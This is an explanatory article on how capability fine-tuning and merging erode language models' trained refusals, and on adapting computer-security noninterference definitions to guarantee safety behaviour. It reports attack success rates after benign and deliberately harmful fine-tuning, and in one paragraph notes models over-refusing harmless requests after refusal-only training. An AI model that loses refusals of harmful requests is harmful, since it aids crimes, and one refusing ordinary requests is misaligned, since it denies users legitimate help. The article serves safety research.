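# Noninterference Guarantees for Preserving AI Safety Behaviour Through Capability Updates

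## Why capability updates put safety behaviour at risk

Developers keep changing a language model long after they have trained it to behave safely, usually to give it a new skill such as writing code or answering medical questions. Such a capability update can weaken the model's safety behaviour, meaning what it does on safety-relevant inputs, such as refusing to help with a robbery. This can happen even when the new training data contain nothing harmful. Noninterference is a property from computer security in which one set of inputs has no effect on a specified set of outputs. In AI safety, a noninterference guarantee would establish, before anyone uses the updated model, that the update has not changed its safety behaviour.

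*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this risk. When asked for instructions on robbing a bank, Meta's chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers, "I can't fulfill that request." After brief further training on 1,600 everyday instructions and answers, it starts to lay out a plan for the robbery. If it is instead given the same amount of training on school arithmetic problems, it still refuses.

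### Weights and updates

A language model computes, from the text so far, a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Billions of numbers, the model's weights, determine the result. During training, developers measure how poorly the model predicts the text they want, and this measure is the loss. They then compute the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and move the weights a small step the opposite way:

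θ′ = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ is the full list of weights, L is the loss on the current batch of examples, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent, the usual update rule, which computes new weights from old weights and new data. The loss covers only the examples in the batch. If the batch holds arithmetic problems, the step moves the weights in a direction that improves arithmetic, and no term in the formula measures the effect on refusals.

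Pretraining runs this procedure over an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning runs it again, more briefly, on a smaller set of prompts with target answers. The loss is then the sum of −log p(answer | prompt; θ) over the set, so each step tends to make the target answers more probable. Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. A cheaper and very common alternative is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), in which the developer freezes a weight matrix W, trains two thin matrices A and B, and adds their product to the original:

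W′ = W + (α/r) BA

The rank r is the width of the thin matrices, and α scales the addition. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 adapter for it has 131,072 trainable numbers, or 0.8% as many. Even with so few trainable numbers, BA can change every entry of W′.

Merging adds skills without another training run by arithmetically combining the weights of several fine-tuned versions of one original model. In a simple case, the merged weights are θ₀ + λ₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + λ₂(θ₂ − θ₀), where θ₀ is the original model, θ₁ and θ₂ are the fine-tuned versions, and each λ scales one version's change from the original. Developers can fine-tune a mixture of experts (MoE) like any other model. In this architecture, a router sends each token to a few of many parallel subnetworks, called experts. Each token therefore uses only part of the weights, which makes an MoE seem well suited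 to keeping skills separate.

### Where refusals come from

Developers train refusals in much the same way as they train skills. One fine-tuning set in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) has 10,000 records, half of them safety prompts and half general ones. The target answers refuse the safety prompts, pointing to a legitimate alternative, and help with the general ones. Real mixtures are larger and have a smaller share of safety data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the data behind Olmo 3, a model with a published training recipe. Of about 2.1 million fine-tuning examples, 227,579 teach tool use and 186,345 teach Python algorithms, while two safety sets contribute 49,373 and 10,957, together just under 3% of the total. All of these examples update the same weights. Training also happens in stages. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers began fine-tuning the Instruct version from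 weights they had already fine-tuned for step-by-step reasoning.

Safety training can also interfere with a model's helpfulness. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026), training on refusals alone made models refuse harmless requests. Three of the five models refused more than 80% of them within ten training steps, and the other two did so by step 30.

Some safety mechanisms sit outside the model. Llama Guard 3, for example, is a second language model that Meta trained to label requests and responses as safe or unsafe. *Enmo Safety* (2026) describes a software wrapper that checks the input, adds safety guidance and screens the output without changing the model. Many developers use both kinds, and the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this practice of combining safeguards across training, deployment and monitoring defence-in-depth.

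Fine-tuning a chat model leaves the weights of a separate classifier unchanged, but it changes the text that the classifier has to judge. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions and found that some then answered safety questions with a single letter. Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. A classifier can therefore become less reliable even when an update does not touch it. Refusals trained into the chat model's own weights are more exposed to updates than a separate classifier is, and most of the measurements concern them.

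### How large the damage is

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made the problem widely known in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They wrote 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories and had GPT-4 score each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. They then fine-tuned two models on one pass through Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of responses with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. Dolly, a similar dataset, had somewhat smaller effects. Mixing refusal examples into the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate only to 19.7% at best. A deliberate attack using just ten harmful examples raised the rate to 88.8%.

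More recent results show that benign fine-tuning can come close to that figure. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples for about 25 gradient steps (five passes in batches of 20). The attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests the model complies with, rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. They also tested two variants that had first received extra refusal training, one with 256 examples and the other with about 10,000. Both variants had an attack success rate of 0% before the benign fine-tuning, and the rate rose in both afterwards.

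| Attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (%) | Before | Full fine-tuning, 100 examples | Full fine-tuning, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 0.0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 0.0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved similarly under full fine-tuning, ending between 63.6% and 72.4% after 100 examples. LoRA did much less damage with that many examples, but the protection wore off as the dataset grew.

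In tests by Guo and colleagues, leaving out training examples whose gradients conflict with safety usually reduced the damage but did not prevent it. They used two published ranking methods, each time keeping the 100 Alpaca examples least in conflict. With the first method, the rate for the three Llama variants was between 52.7% and 54.6%, compared with 63.4% to 83.0% for random examples. With the second, it was between 61.8% and 70.6%, and the variant with the most refusal training did worse than with random selection (70.6% against 63.4%).

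These figures come from models that are small by current standards, and the averages rest on two random seeds. Full fine-tuning on the same 100 examples also lowered the released Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad exam-style test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. A developer who saw that drop would probably discard the update for reasons unrelated to safety. The loss of safety behaviour was also easy to repair. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after a 100-example update, and 50 did so after a 5,000-example update.

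The broadest survey so far, by Cao and colleagues, found a more moderate effect. They made 138 benign fine-tunes of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights, and 84 of the fine-tunes raised compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 percentage points. The effect depended heavily on the type of data. Among the seven models that are not mixtures of experts, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA runs and Dolly in 18 of 21, and harmful compliance rose by a median of 22 points for each dataset. School arithmetic and medical exam questions mostly changed refusals by only a few points, except in OLMo-2-13B, where arithmetic training raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points. The one mixture-of-experts model was affected less than most, but the instruction-style datasets still raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0.7% to between 11% and 22%.

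Benign fine-tuning can also leave a model safer. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used LoRA on four small models and chose settings by how well each model performed its new task, as a practitioner would. Llama Guard flagged 27.0% of the original Qwen-4B model's responses to safety questions as harmful, compared with 8.5% after arithmetic training. Harmfulness generally rose in the first passes over the data and then fell again. The direction of the change could also depend on the test. After arithmetic training, Llama-8B looked safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another. Because a given gain in skill does not bring a fixed change in safety, the effect of any particular update is hard to predict.

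Screening training data for harmful content is not enough to preserve safety behaviour either. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on harmless data that trained them out of refusals they had initially given. Llama Guard flagged none of these examples, yet on three benchmarks the average harmfulness of the models' answers to harmful requests reached 1.9 to 2.8 on a five-point scale where 1 is a clear refusal. Fine-tuning on a cleaned version of the ordinary Alpaca data left the average between 1.0 and 1.7. This weak effect of Alpaca data contrasts with the results of Guo's and Cao's teams, but the studies differ in data, training settings and scoring, so it is unclear which difference explains the contrast.

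Safety behaviour can also weaken within a developer's own training pipeline. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) measured Olmo 3 at successive stages of training in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. After supervised fine-tuning, the Instruct version gave unsafe answers to 3.0% of the requests in one benchmark and 4.8% in another. After preference training and reinforcement learning, the rates were 3.9% and 9.8%. The final version was still far safer than the pretrained model, which had rates of 39.0% and 35.4%, but it was less safe than it had been after supervised fine-tuning. Each stage used different data and objectives, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause of the increase.

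*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that merging adapters may also invalidate the safety assumptions under which developers tested each one.

### Testing again, or knowing in advance

The usual precaution is to retest the model after every update. Qi and colleagues recommended an automated audit with a large collection of harmful instructions, and advised against releasing any model that fails it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that developers should recheck earlier repairs whenever the weights change.

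Developers have to test a model's safety again after every update and repair what fails. In the survey by Cao and colleagues, runs with the same model and dataset but different random seeds differed in harmful compliance by as much as 26 points, so a good result for one run does not carry over to the next. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) argues that black-box tests of a model before an update cannot guarantee how it will behave afterwards. Tests also cover only the requests that somebody thought to include. Because repairs can be cheap, re-testing may still be reasonable for a small model that changes twice a year. It seems harder to justify for a model that changes every week, or where a single missed failure could do serious harm. A guarantee given in advance might replace that testing, or at least narrow it to the behaviour that the guarantee leaves open.

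## What noninterference means in computer security

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference in 1982. Until then, most formal accounts of computer security were rules stating which user may read or write which file. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, points out that it is easy to build a system that follows such rules to the letter and is still obviously insecure. Noninterference restricts only the effect that one user's actions can have on what another user sees, and leaves open how the system enforces this.

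### The 1982 definition

Goguen and Meseguer treat a system as a state machine. Purdue University's *Noninterference and Nondeducibility*, a set of lecture slides, gives its main parts:

- a set of states, with an initial state s₀
- a set of users, and a set of commands they can give
- a function do(s, u, c), the next state when user u gives command c in state s
- a function out(s, u), what user u sees in state s

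Let w be a sequence of commands, each with the name of the user who gives it, and let run(w) be the state that the machine reaches from s₀ after carrying out w. For a user g, purge(w) is the same sequence without g's commands, with the rest in their original order. User g does not interfere with user v if, for every sequence w,

out(run(w), v) = out(run(purge(w)), v)

This means v sees exactly what v would have seen if g had never used the machine. The definition covers every sequence, including very long ones and ones nobody expects.

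The Purdue slides also list the model's assumptions: the initial state holds nothing sensitive, information enters only through commands, and users learn things only through outputs. If any of these is false of the real system, information can escape by another path even when the equation holds.

### A machine small enough to check by hand

Suppose a machine stores two bits, a and b, both 0 at the start. Alice has one command, *flip*, which changes a from 0 to 1 or back. Bob has one command, *press*, which does the same to b, and Bob sees only b. Alice does not interfere with Bob, because b depends only on whether Bob has pressed an odd or even number of times, and purging Alice's commands leaves that number unchanged.

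Now alter one rule, so that *press* changes b only while a is 0.

| Commands | Bob sees, original machine | Bob sees, altered machine | Bob sees, altered machine, without Alice's commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| flip | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| press, flip | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| flip, press | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| flip, flip, press | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sequence "flip, press" violates noninterference on the altered machine, because Bob sees 0 with Alice's command and 1 without it. Alice's command changes how the machine responds to Bob's next command but doesn't change b itself, so the effect appears only when Bob issues that command. A tester who tried only the other three sequences would have found no violation.

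### Why one run is not enough

Equivalently, Bob must see the same thing after any two command sequences w and w′ that differ only in Alice's commands, meaning that purge(w) = purge(w′). The purge form implies this because Bob's view after w equals his view after purge(w), which is the same sequence as purge(w′), and his view after purge(w′) equals his view after w′. Conversely, the purge form is the special case where w′ = purge(w).

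Many requirements on programs apply to one run at a time. For example, "the program never divides by zero" is true or false of each run, and a program meets the requirement if all its runs do. Computer scientists call this a trace property, where a trace is the record of one run. Noninterference is not a trace property, because checking it requires comparing runs. On the altered machine, the run "flip, press" ends with Bob seeing 0. That run alone doesn't reveal a fault, because a machine on which *press* does nothing would produce the same run, and there Alice has no influence on Bob. The fault appears only in comparison with the run "press", which ends with Bob seeing 1.

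In *Hyperproperties* (2009), Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term hyperproperty for a requirement on a system's whole set of runs. They give secure information flow as an example of a policy that trace properties cannot express. For a deterministic machine like this one, two runs are enough to refute noninterference, but confirming it requires an argument that covers all pairs of runs.

### From all runs to single steps

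Nobody can try every sequence, since sequences have no maximum length. Goguen and Meseguer's solution was the unwinding theorem, which Rushby presents with three conditions. The person doing the proof first decides which states look alike to Bob, written s ~ t. This relation must sort the states into groups that do not overlap. The conditions are:

- Output consistency: if s ~ t, Bob sees the same output in s and in t.
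- Step consistency: if s ~ t, then giving the same command in both states leads to two states that again look alike.
- Local respect: a command from Alice leads from any state s to a state that looks like s to Bob.

We can show that these conditions are enough by comparing two copies of the machine, one running w and the other running purge(w), one command at a time. When the next command is Bob's, both copies carry it out, and step consistency keeps them alike to Bob. When it is Alice's, only the copy running w carries it out, and local respect keeps them alike to Bob. At the end, output consistency ensures that Bob sees the same thing on both.

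For the original two-bit machine, let two states look alike when they have the same b. With four states and two commands, there are eight single steps to check. *Flip* never changes b, *press* always changes it, and Bob's output is b itself, so all three conditions hold.

The conditions cannot all hold on the altered machine. Write each state as (a, b). *Flip* leads from (0, 0) to (1, 0), so local respect requires these two states to look alike to Bob. But *press* leads from (0, 0) to (0, 1) and leaves (1, 0) unchanged. Bob then sees 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so step consistency and output consistency together require (0, 0) and (1, 0) to look different to him. Rushby also proved the converse of the theorem, that every secure machine has some relation that satisfies the conditions. Finding such a relation for a large system can still be hard.

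Rushby uses unwinding to work out when access control is enough to ensure noninterference. Suppose the machine's memory consists of separate locations, and a table lists which ones each user may observe or alter. If Bob can observe no location that Alice can alter, Alice cannot interfere with Bob, provided that the machine behaves as the table implies. Each output must depend only on locations that its user may observe. A command may change only locations that its user may alter, and the new values may depend only on locations that its user may observe. The altered machine breaks this last rule because Bob's *press* reads a, which holds Alice's data, so keeping their data in separate locations does not prevent interference.

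### Secrecy and integrity

Goguen and Meseguer's theory was used early on mainly to protect military secrets. In this confidentiality reading, Alice works with classified files, Bob has no clearance, and noninterference means that Bob can learn nothing about what Alice does. In the integrity reading, Alice is untrusted, Bob relies on the output, and noninterference means that nothing Alice does can corrupt what Bob receives. The same equation expresses both readings. The integrity reading applies to model updates because the concern is that new training data will affect safety behaviour.

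The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, which describes a verified operating-system kernel, uses "integrity" in a narrower sense, to mean preventing an application from modifying data without authorisation. This is weaker than noninterference, because Alice never modifies b on the altered machine but still controls whether Bob's button works. Write protection ensures local respect, but step consistency needs a separate argument.

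### Permitted flows

Plain noninterference is too strict for many useful systems. A login screen has to reveal whether a guess matches the secret password, and a statistics office may want to publish the average of confidential salaries. Security researchers call such deliberate release declassification. One way to allow it in the two-run form is to compare only runs that would release the same information, so two salary databases must look the same to Bob only if they have the same average. The counterpart for integrity is endorsement, in which a trusted check lets selected untrusted input through.

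In another approach, the policy specifies the route that information may take. Rushby's main example is a device that encrypts network messages. Messages arrive in plain text on its "red" side. Their bodies pass through an encryption unit and their headers through a bypass, and the "black" side sends the result out. Red must be able to affect black, but only through those two components. Plain noninterference cannot express this requirement, because forbidding red to interfere with black would block every message, and allowing it would let red send plain text directly to black. The policy is intransitive because red may influence the encryption unit and the bypass, and these may influence black, but red may not influence black directly.

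Haigh and Young solved the problem in the 1980s by changing the purge so that it deletes a command only if no permitted chain of later commands could carry its effect to the observer. Rushby illustrates this with four users, U, V, W and X, and three registers, u, v and x, that start at 0. U sets u to 1, V sets v to 2, W sets x to the sum of u and v, and X reads x. The policy lets U and V influence W, and W influence X.

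- After "U, V", the new purge deletes both commands from X's point of view, because W has not acted. X must see 0, and does.
- After "U, V, W", the purge deletes nothing, and X may see 3.
- In an insecure variant, X reads the sum of u and v directly. It then sees 3 after "U, V", although it should see 0.

Unwinding still works with a weaker form of step consistency, in which what X sees after a command may depend on what X could see before it and on what the user giving the command could see.

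This guarantee covers only the route information takes, so an encryption unit that passed plain text through unchanged would still satisfy the policy. Rushby notes that specifying what the intermediate components must do is a separate problem. *Architectural Refinement and Notions of Intransitive Noninterference* (van der Meyden, 2012) studies a spectrum of definitions of intransitive noninterference.

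### Randomness and approximation

So far a sequence of commands has fixed the output exactly. In a system that uses randomness, the same commands can give different outputs, so the definition has to specify what counts as no effect. One weak option, nondeducibility, requires only that Bob's observations never rule out any possible input from Alice. The Purdue slides use a cipher to show why this can be too weak. The cipher flips each bit of a secret message whenever a corresponding random bit is 1, then sends the result to Bob. Any output is compatible with any message, so the cipher satisfies nondeducibility. This remains true if each random bit has a 99% chance of being 0, even though Bob can then read almost the whole message.

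Probabilistic noninterference compares probabilities instead. Alice's commands must leave the probability of every output that Bob might see unchanged. If the cipher's random bits are part of the machine and come from a fair coin, it passes, because Bob sees 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the message is. An approximate version tolerates a small difference ε. For every sequence w and every set E of possible outputs,

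| P(Bob's output is in E, after w) − P(Bob's output is in E, after purge(w)) | ≤ ε

With the 99% coin, Bob receives a 0 with probability 0.99 if the message bit is 0 and 0.01 if it is 1, so ε must be at least 0.98. With a coin that lands on 0 only 51% of the time, an ε of 0.02 is enough for one bit.

Small differences can add up, however. If each of 50 independent outputs may shift by 0.02, their joint shift can be as large as 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.64. An approximate guarantee must therefore state how many outputs it covers. It must also hold for every w, because the average difference over typical sequences can be small even when the difference on a rare sequence is large.

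### The seL4 proof

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of memory and when they run. In 2013, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, proved an information-flow property for the 8,830 lines of C code that implement it. They used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every logical step of a proof.

The property is an intransitive form of noninterference that compares two runs of the system. Whoever configures the system divides it into partitions and sets a policy for which partitions may send information to which. The two runs start from reachable states that agree on the data of the scheduler, which decides what runs next, and on the contents of every partition that the policy allows to influence a given partition p during the next n steps. After those n steps, p must have the same contents in both runs. The property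 hides what other partitions contain, but not the fact that they ran, because every partition may know the schedule.

Murray and colleagues reduced this to a condition on single steps. If the policy forbids the running partition from influencing partition p, an earlier integrity proof shows that the step leaves p unchanged, a property called local respect. If the policy allows it, the team had to show that p's new contents depend only on the previous contents of p, the scheduler and the running partition, which took most of the work.

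The team proved the property for an abstract specification of the kernel, then used an earlier proof that the C code implements this specification. However, noninterference does not always carry over from a specification to the code that implements it. If the specification leaves a choice open, the code might make that choice based on a secret, leaking information while still matching the specification. Removing the open choices that programs could observe took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months. The earlier proof about the C code had taken about 25 person-years. AI agents can now write proofs on a much larger scale. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used them to generate about 6.5 million lines of machine-checked proof for the encryption code of the messaging service Signal. Those proofs still rest on about 26,000 lines of definitions and specifications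 that people have to trust.

The seL4 proof also revealed channels that surprised people who had worked on the kernel for years. The kernel deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so the effect of one partition deleting its reference depends on whether another partition still holds one. The team required the initial setup to include a spare copy of every reference that crosses a partition boundary, stored where no partition could access it, rather than rewriting the kernel.

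That requirement is one of the theorem's assumptions. The 2013 proof also assumed that the rest of the configuration was correct, that the kernel received no interrupts except from the timer, and that devices could not write to memory directly. It further assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and start-up code were correct. It did not cover timing channels, through which one program can, for example, learn about another by measuring how quickly a shared memory cache responds. According to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*, later proofs have removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors, but most of the other assumptions remain. Side channels are a limitation of the confidentiality proof, but not of the integrity proof. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) describes continuing work on verifying protection against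 timing channels.

A proof about one version of a system does not automatically cover the next. The 2013 theorem required one fixed schedule for the life of the system. In June, Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the seL4 proofs, announced that it had extended them to a kernel that can switch schedules while running. In August, it completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors, after separate proofs of correctness and integrity for the same hardware.

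The seL4 Foundation reports no functional-correctness defects in the verified code since 2009, but small defects in every class of unverified code. Its *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) lists a fix for a possible kernel crash in cache maintenance, which is assumed correct in the proofs. For the next version, according to its *seL4 News*, developers audited code that the proofs do not cover and fixed further problems, some of which Anthropic had reported.

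## Stating noninterference for a model update

Goguen and Meseguer define noninterference for users who give commands to a machine. To apply their definition to a language model, we have to decide what counts as Alice's commands, Bob's view and the machine. Under the integrity reading, the capability data are the untrusted input. They may be harmless, but nobody has yet shown how they affect safety behaviour.

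| Goguen and Meseguer's machine | Model update |
|---|---|
| Initial state | Old weights, θ |
| Alice's commands | Capability data, D |
| Function that gives the next state | Update rule U, which turns θ and D into new weights U(θ, D) |
| Bob's view | Probability of every possible response to each prompt in the safety domain, S |
| Purging Alice's commands | Leaving out the capability data |

In a merge, D stands for another model's weights instead of training examples. Training usually involves some randomness, such as the order of the examples. The simplest way to handle this is to make the random seed another input to U and require the property to hold for every seed.

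The safety domain has to be a definite set of prompts. A list of 500 test requests is definite but small. "Every request for help with a violent crime" is closer to what a developer wants, but people will disagree about what belongs in it. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) proves facts about deliberate edits to small networks, and acknowledges that real-world harms may lack a specification precise enough for such proofs. The paper calls its property "feature noninterference", but the input that must not affect the output is a forbidden feature of the prompt, not the training data.

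### Identical behaviour

The strictest version requires the updated model to respond to safety prompts exactly as the old one did. Write p(E | x; θ) for the probability that a model with weights θ answers prompt x with a response in the set E. Then for every dataset D, every x in S and every E,

p(E | x; U(θ, D)) = p(E | x; θ)

This formula translates the purge equation directly. It does not come from a paper on fine-tuning, although research on model merging uses a closely related condition called weight disentanglement. Suppose the old model refuses to plan a bank robbery with probability 0.97. After training on any collection of arithmetic, code or chemistry data, the model must still refuse with probability 0.97, and each wording of the refusal must keep its old probability. Even a gradient step that changes the refusal probability to 0.971 violates the condition. A system could satisfy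 it by routing every prompt in S to an unchanged copy of the old model, provided that updates don't change how prompts are routed.

The guarantee covers every dataset, so it applies in advance to data that nobody has collected yet, including data chosen maliciously. A developer could make a weaker guarantee that covers only some class of datasets, but would then need a reliable way to recognise datasets in that class.

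### Independence from the capability data

Developers sometimes want an update to change safety behaviour, for example by including new refusal examples alongside programming exercises. Let R be the trusted safety data, and let C and C′ be any two sets of capability data. The two-run version requires, for every x in S and every E,

p(E | x; U(θ, R, C)) = p(E | x; U(θ, R, C′))

If the new refusal examples raise the refusal rate for bank robbery from 0.97 to 0.99, the rate must be 0.99 whether C contains Python, arithmetic or nothing. This requirement is closer to the 1982 definition than requiring identical behaviour, because the original purge removes only Alice's commands and keeps everyone else's.

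This version comes from *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023), which divides the training data into domains and gives each user a policy listing the domains the user may draw on. If two datasets agree on those domains, models trained on them must give the user identical output distributions for every query. The paper's concern is secrecy, and one of its examples is a company coding assistant that must not reveal code from repositories an employee cannot open. The same equation becomes a safety condition if the safety data are the only permitted domain and the comparison covers only prompts in S. *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (2023) gives a similar two-dataset definition for the components of a machine-learning system.

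The two-run version compares updated models only with each other, so an update rule that erased every refusal, whatever the capability data, would satisfy it. The developer also needs to test one model, such as the one trained on R alone. If that model is safe enough on S, so is every model trained on R plus some capability data, because they all behave identically on S.

### Bounded change

A looser requirement lets the outputs move by a set distance ε. For every D, every x in S and every E,

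| p(E | x; U(θ, D)) − p(E | x; θ) | ≤ ε

Noninterference for a model update is approximate noninterference with the old model as the baseline. With ε = 0.05, a refusal rate of 0.97 is allowed to fall to 0.92 or rise to 1. The bound has to apply to whole responses, because small changes in the probabilities of single tokens can add up over a long response.

Even when the bound applies to whole responses, a small ε can permit a serious change. If the old model refuses a prompt 99.9% of the time, the bound lets compliance rise from 0.1% to 5.1%. Someone who asks 20 times would then have a 65% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, compared with 2% before. Uddin and colleagues raise a related objection to certificates that limit only how far outputs move on a fixed set of prompts. They argue that a small movement can still include damage to other behaviour.

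Limiting the ratio between probabilities would address the problem of rare responses. Differential privacy, a standard way to protect individual records in a dataset, sets such a limit. *Formal Verification of Differential Privacy for Interactive Systems* (2011) defines "differential noninterference", under which changing one data point can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019) uses a similar ratio to compare a model after one training example is removed with a model trained without that example. This limit is hard to apply to capability updates because the exponent grows with the number of data points changed. If ε is 0.01 for one example, changing 1,000 examples could multiply a probability by up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is too large a factor to provide any protection.

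Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, state a two-sided bound for language models. They identify a small set of internal features, less than 2% of the total, that contribute to refusals, and add a training penalty for changing them. Their theorem states that if the measured drift in these features is at most ε, the average refusal probability changes by at most C√ε in either direction, where C is a constant. Because this is an average over prompts, a rise in refusal probability on one prompt can offset a fall on another. The bound also depends on the choice of features, which Liu and colleagues checked by experiment. If refusals depended on other features too, those could change while the measured drift stayed small.

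### No loss of safety

Few developers would object to an update that made a model refuse more robbery requests. Let h(x; θ) be the probability of a harmful response to x. A one-sided requirement is that, for every D and every x in S,

h(x; U(θ, D)) ≤ h(x; θ) + ε

where ε may be zero. An update that cuts harmful responses to a prompt from 10% to 1% violates a two-sided limit of 0.05 but satisfies this one. So does an update that makes the model refuse everything, if S contains only harmful requests. The developer has to rule that out with a separate requirement on harmless prompts.

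The formula above is again a translation, and the published one-sided definitions relax it in different ways. Liu and colleagues call it safety degradation when the average refusal probability over a set of harmful prompts falls by more than δ. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, work with individual examples, each a prompt with a safe reply. For each one they compute

Δ = log p(safe reply | prompt; old weights) − log p(safe reply | prompt; new weights)

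and require that Δ exceed a threshold τ on no more than a fraction α of the examples. In their main experiments τ was 0.1 and α was 0.05, so the probability of the safe reply could fall by more than about 10% on at most one example in 20. They use this as a constraint while training on a given dataset, and do not prove it for every dataset. The measure also follows one particular reply, so a model that begins to refuse in different words gets a worse score without being less safe.

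A simpler count comes from research on updating classifiers. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines a negative flip as an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of all inputs that are negative flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) applies the idea to new versions of language models, but divides the number of negative flips by the number of inputs the old model got right.

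Suppose an old model refuses 950 of 1,000 harmful requests and the updated one refuses 960. The new model might still comply with 20 requests that the old one refused, while refusing 30 that the old one answered. The negative flip rate is then 2% of all requests, or 2.1% of the 950 that the old model refused. A strict no-loss requirement rules out those 20 flips, regardless of improvements on other requests.

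### A bounded average failure rate

The weakest version drops the comparison with the old model. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, define a δ-safe update mechanism M as one that satisfies, for every dataset D,

E[ φ(θ + M(θ, D), x, y) ] ≤ δ

M(θ, D) is the change to the weights, so θ + M(θ, D) equals U(θ, D). E is the average over inputs x and correct labels y from a fixed distribution, and φ measures how badly the model does on them. In their experiments, φ was one minus the accuracy on an earlier task. For refusals, φ could be 1 when the model complies with a harmful request and 0 when it refuses, and the condition would then limit the attack success rate to δ.

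If the old model complies with 1% of harmful requests and δ is 5%, the definition allows an update to raise that rate to 5%. The definition therefore sets a safety limit for each updated model and is no longer noninterference in the original sense, though it still requires the limit to hold for every dataset.

A model can also have a low average failure rate and still fail completely on one topic. If questions about explosives make up 5% of the prompts, a model that always complies with them and never with the rest has an average failure rate of 5%, which still meets the limit. More generally, Entesari and Fazlyab prove that a limit of μ on average degradation allows a fraction α of examples to exceed a threshold τ whenever ατ is less than μ.

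Nobody can measure the exact average over all prompts, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues add a margin for sampling error. For scores between 0 and 1, a random sample of N prompts supports the limit δ with confidence 1 − β if the measured average is at most

δ − √( log(1/β) / 2N )

With 1,000 prompts and 95% confidence, the margin is about 3.9 percentage points, so certifying a limit of 5% requires a measured failure rate of no more than about 1.1%. The calculation assumes that the prompts are drawn independently from the distribution in the definition, but users who search for weaknesses will not send prompts that follow that distribution. Another version of the definition covers a series of updates and requires the model to stay within the limit on every earlier task.

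The table applies four of the requirements to a toy safety domain with two harmful requests, which the model can only comply with or refuse. The old model complies with probability 0.04 for request A and 0.10 for request B. The table omits independence from the capability data because violating that requirement takes at least two updates.

| Compliance after update (A, B) | Identical behaviour | Change of at most 0.05 | No loss of safety (ε = 0) | Average failure of at most 0.10 |
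|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04, 0.10 | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| 0.00, 0.02 | Violated | Violated | Met | Met |
| 0.06, 0.08 | Violated | Met | Violated | Met |
| 0.00, 0.18 | Violated | Violated | Violated | Met |
| 0.04, 0.20 | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

"Met" applies only to the update in that row. A guarantee would need the same result for every dataset.

An update rule that ignores its data and returns the old weights satisfies all five versions, although Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that, for the average failure rate, the old model must already be within the limit. Their definition does not require any improvement on the new task, since "every dataset" includes data with nothing useful to learn. Satisfying noninterference therefore does not show that an update rule is useful. Because what matters in practice is how much a model can still learn under the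 guarantee, they look for the largest region of weights they can certify.

### Same behaviour, different response to training

It might seem that a developer could establish noninterference by studying the old model's behaviour closely enough. A model with two weights shows why this fails. Let

f(x) = w₂w₁x

The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give f(x) = x, so the two models agree on every input. Now train each on a single example, x = 1 with a target of 0.9, using half the squared error as the loss. The error is 0.1 in both cases. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step size times the error is 0.01, and one step of gradient descent gives

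w₁′ = w₁ − 0.01w₂
w₂′ = w₂ − 0.01w₁

| Weights before | Weights after | f(1) before | f(1) after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0.99, 0.99) | 1 | 0.98 |
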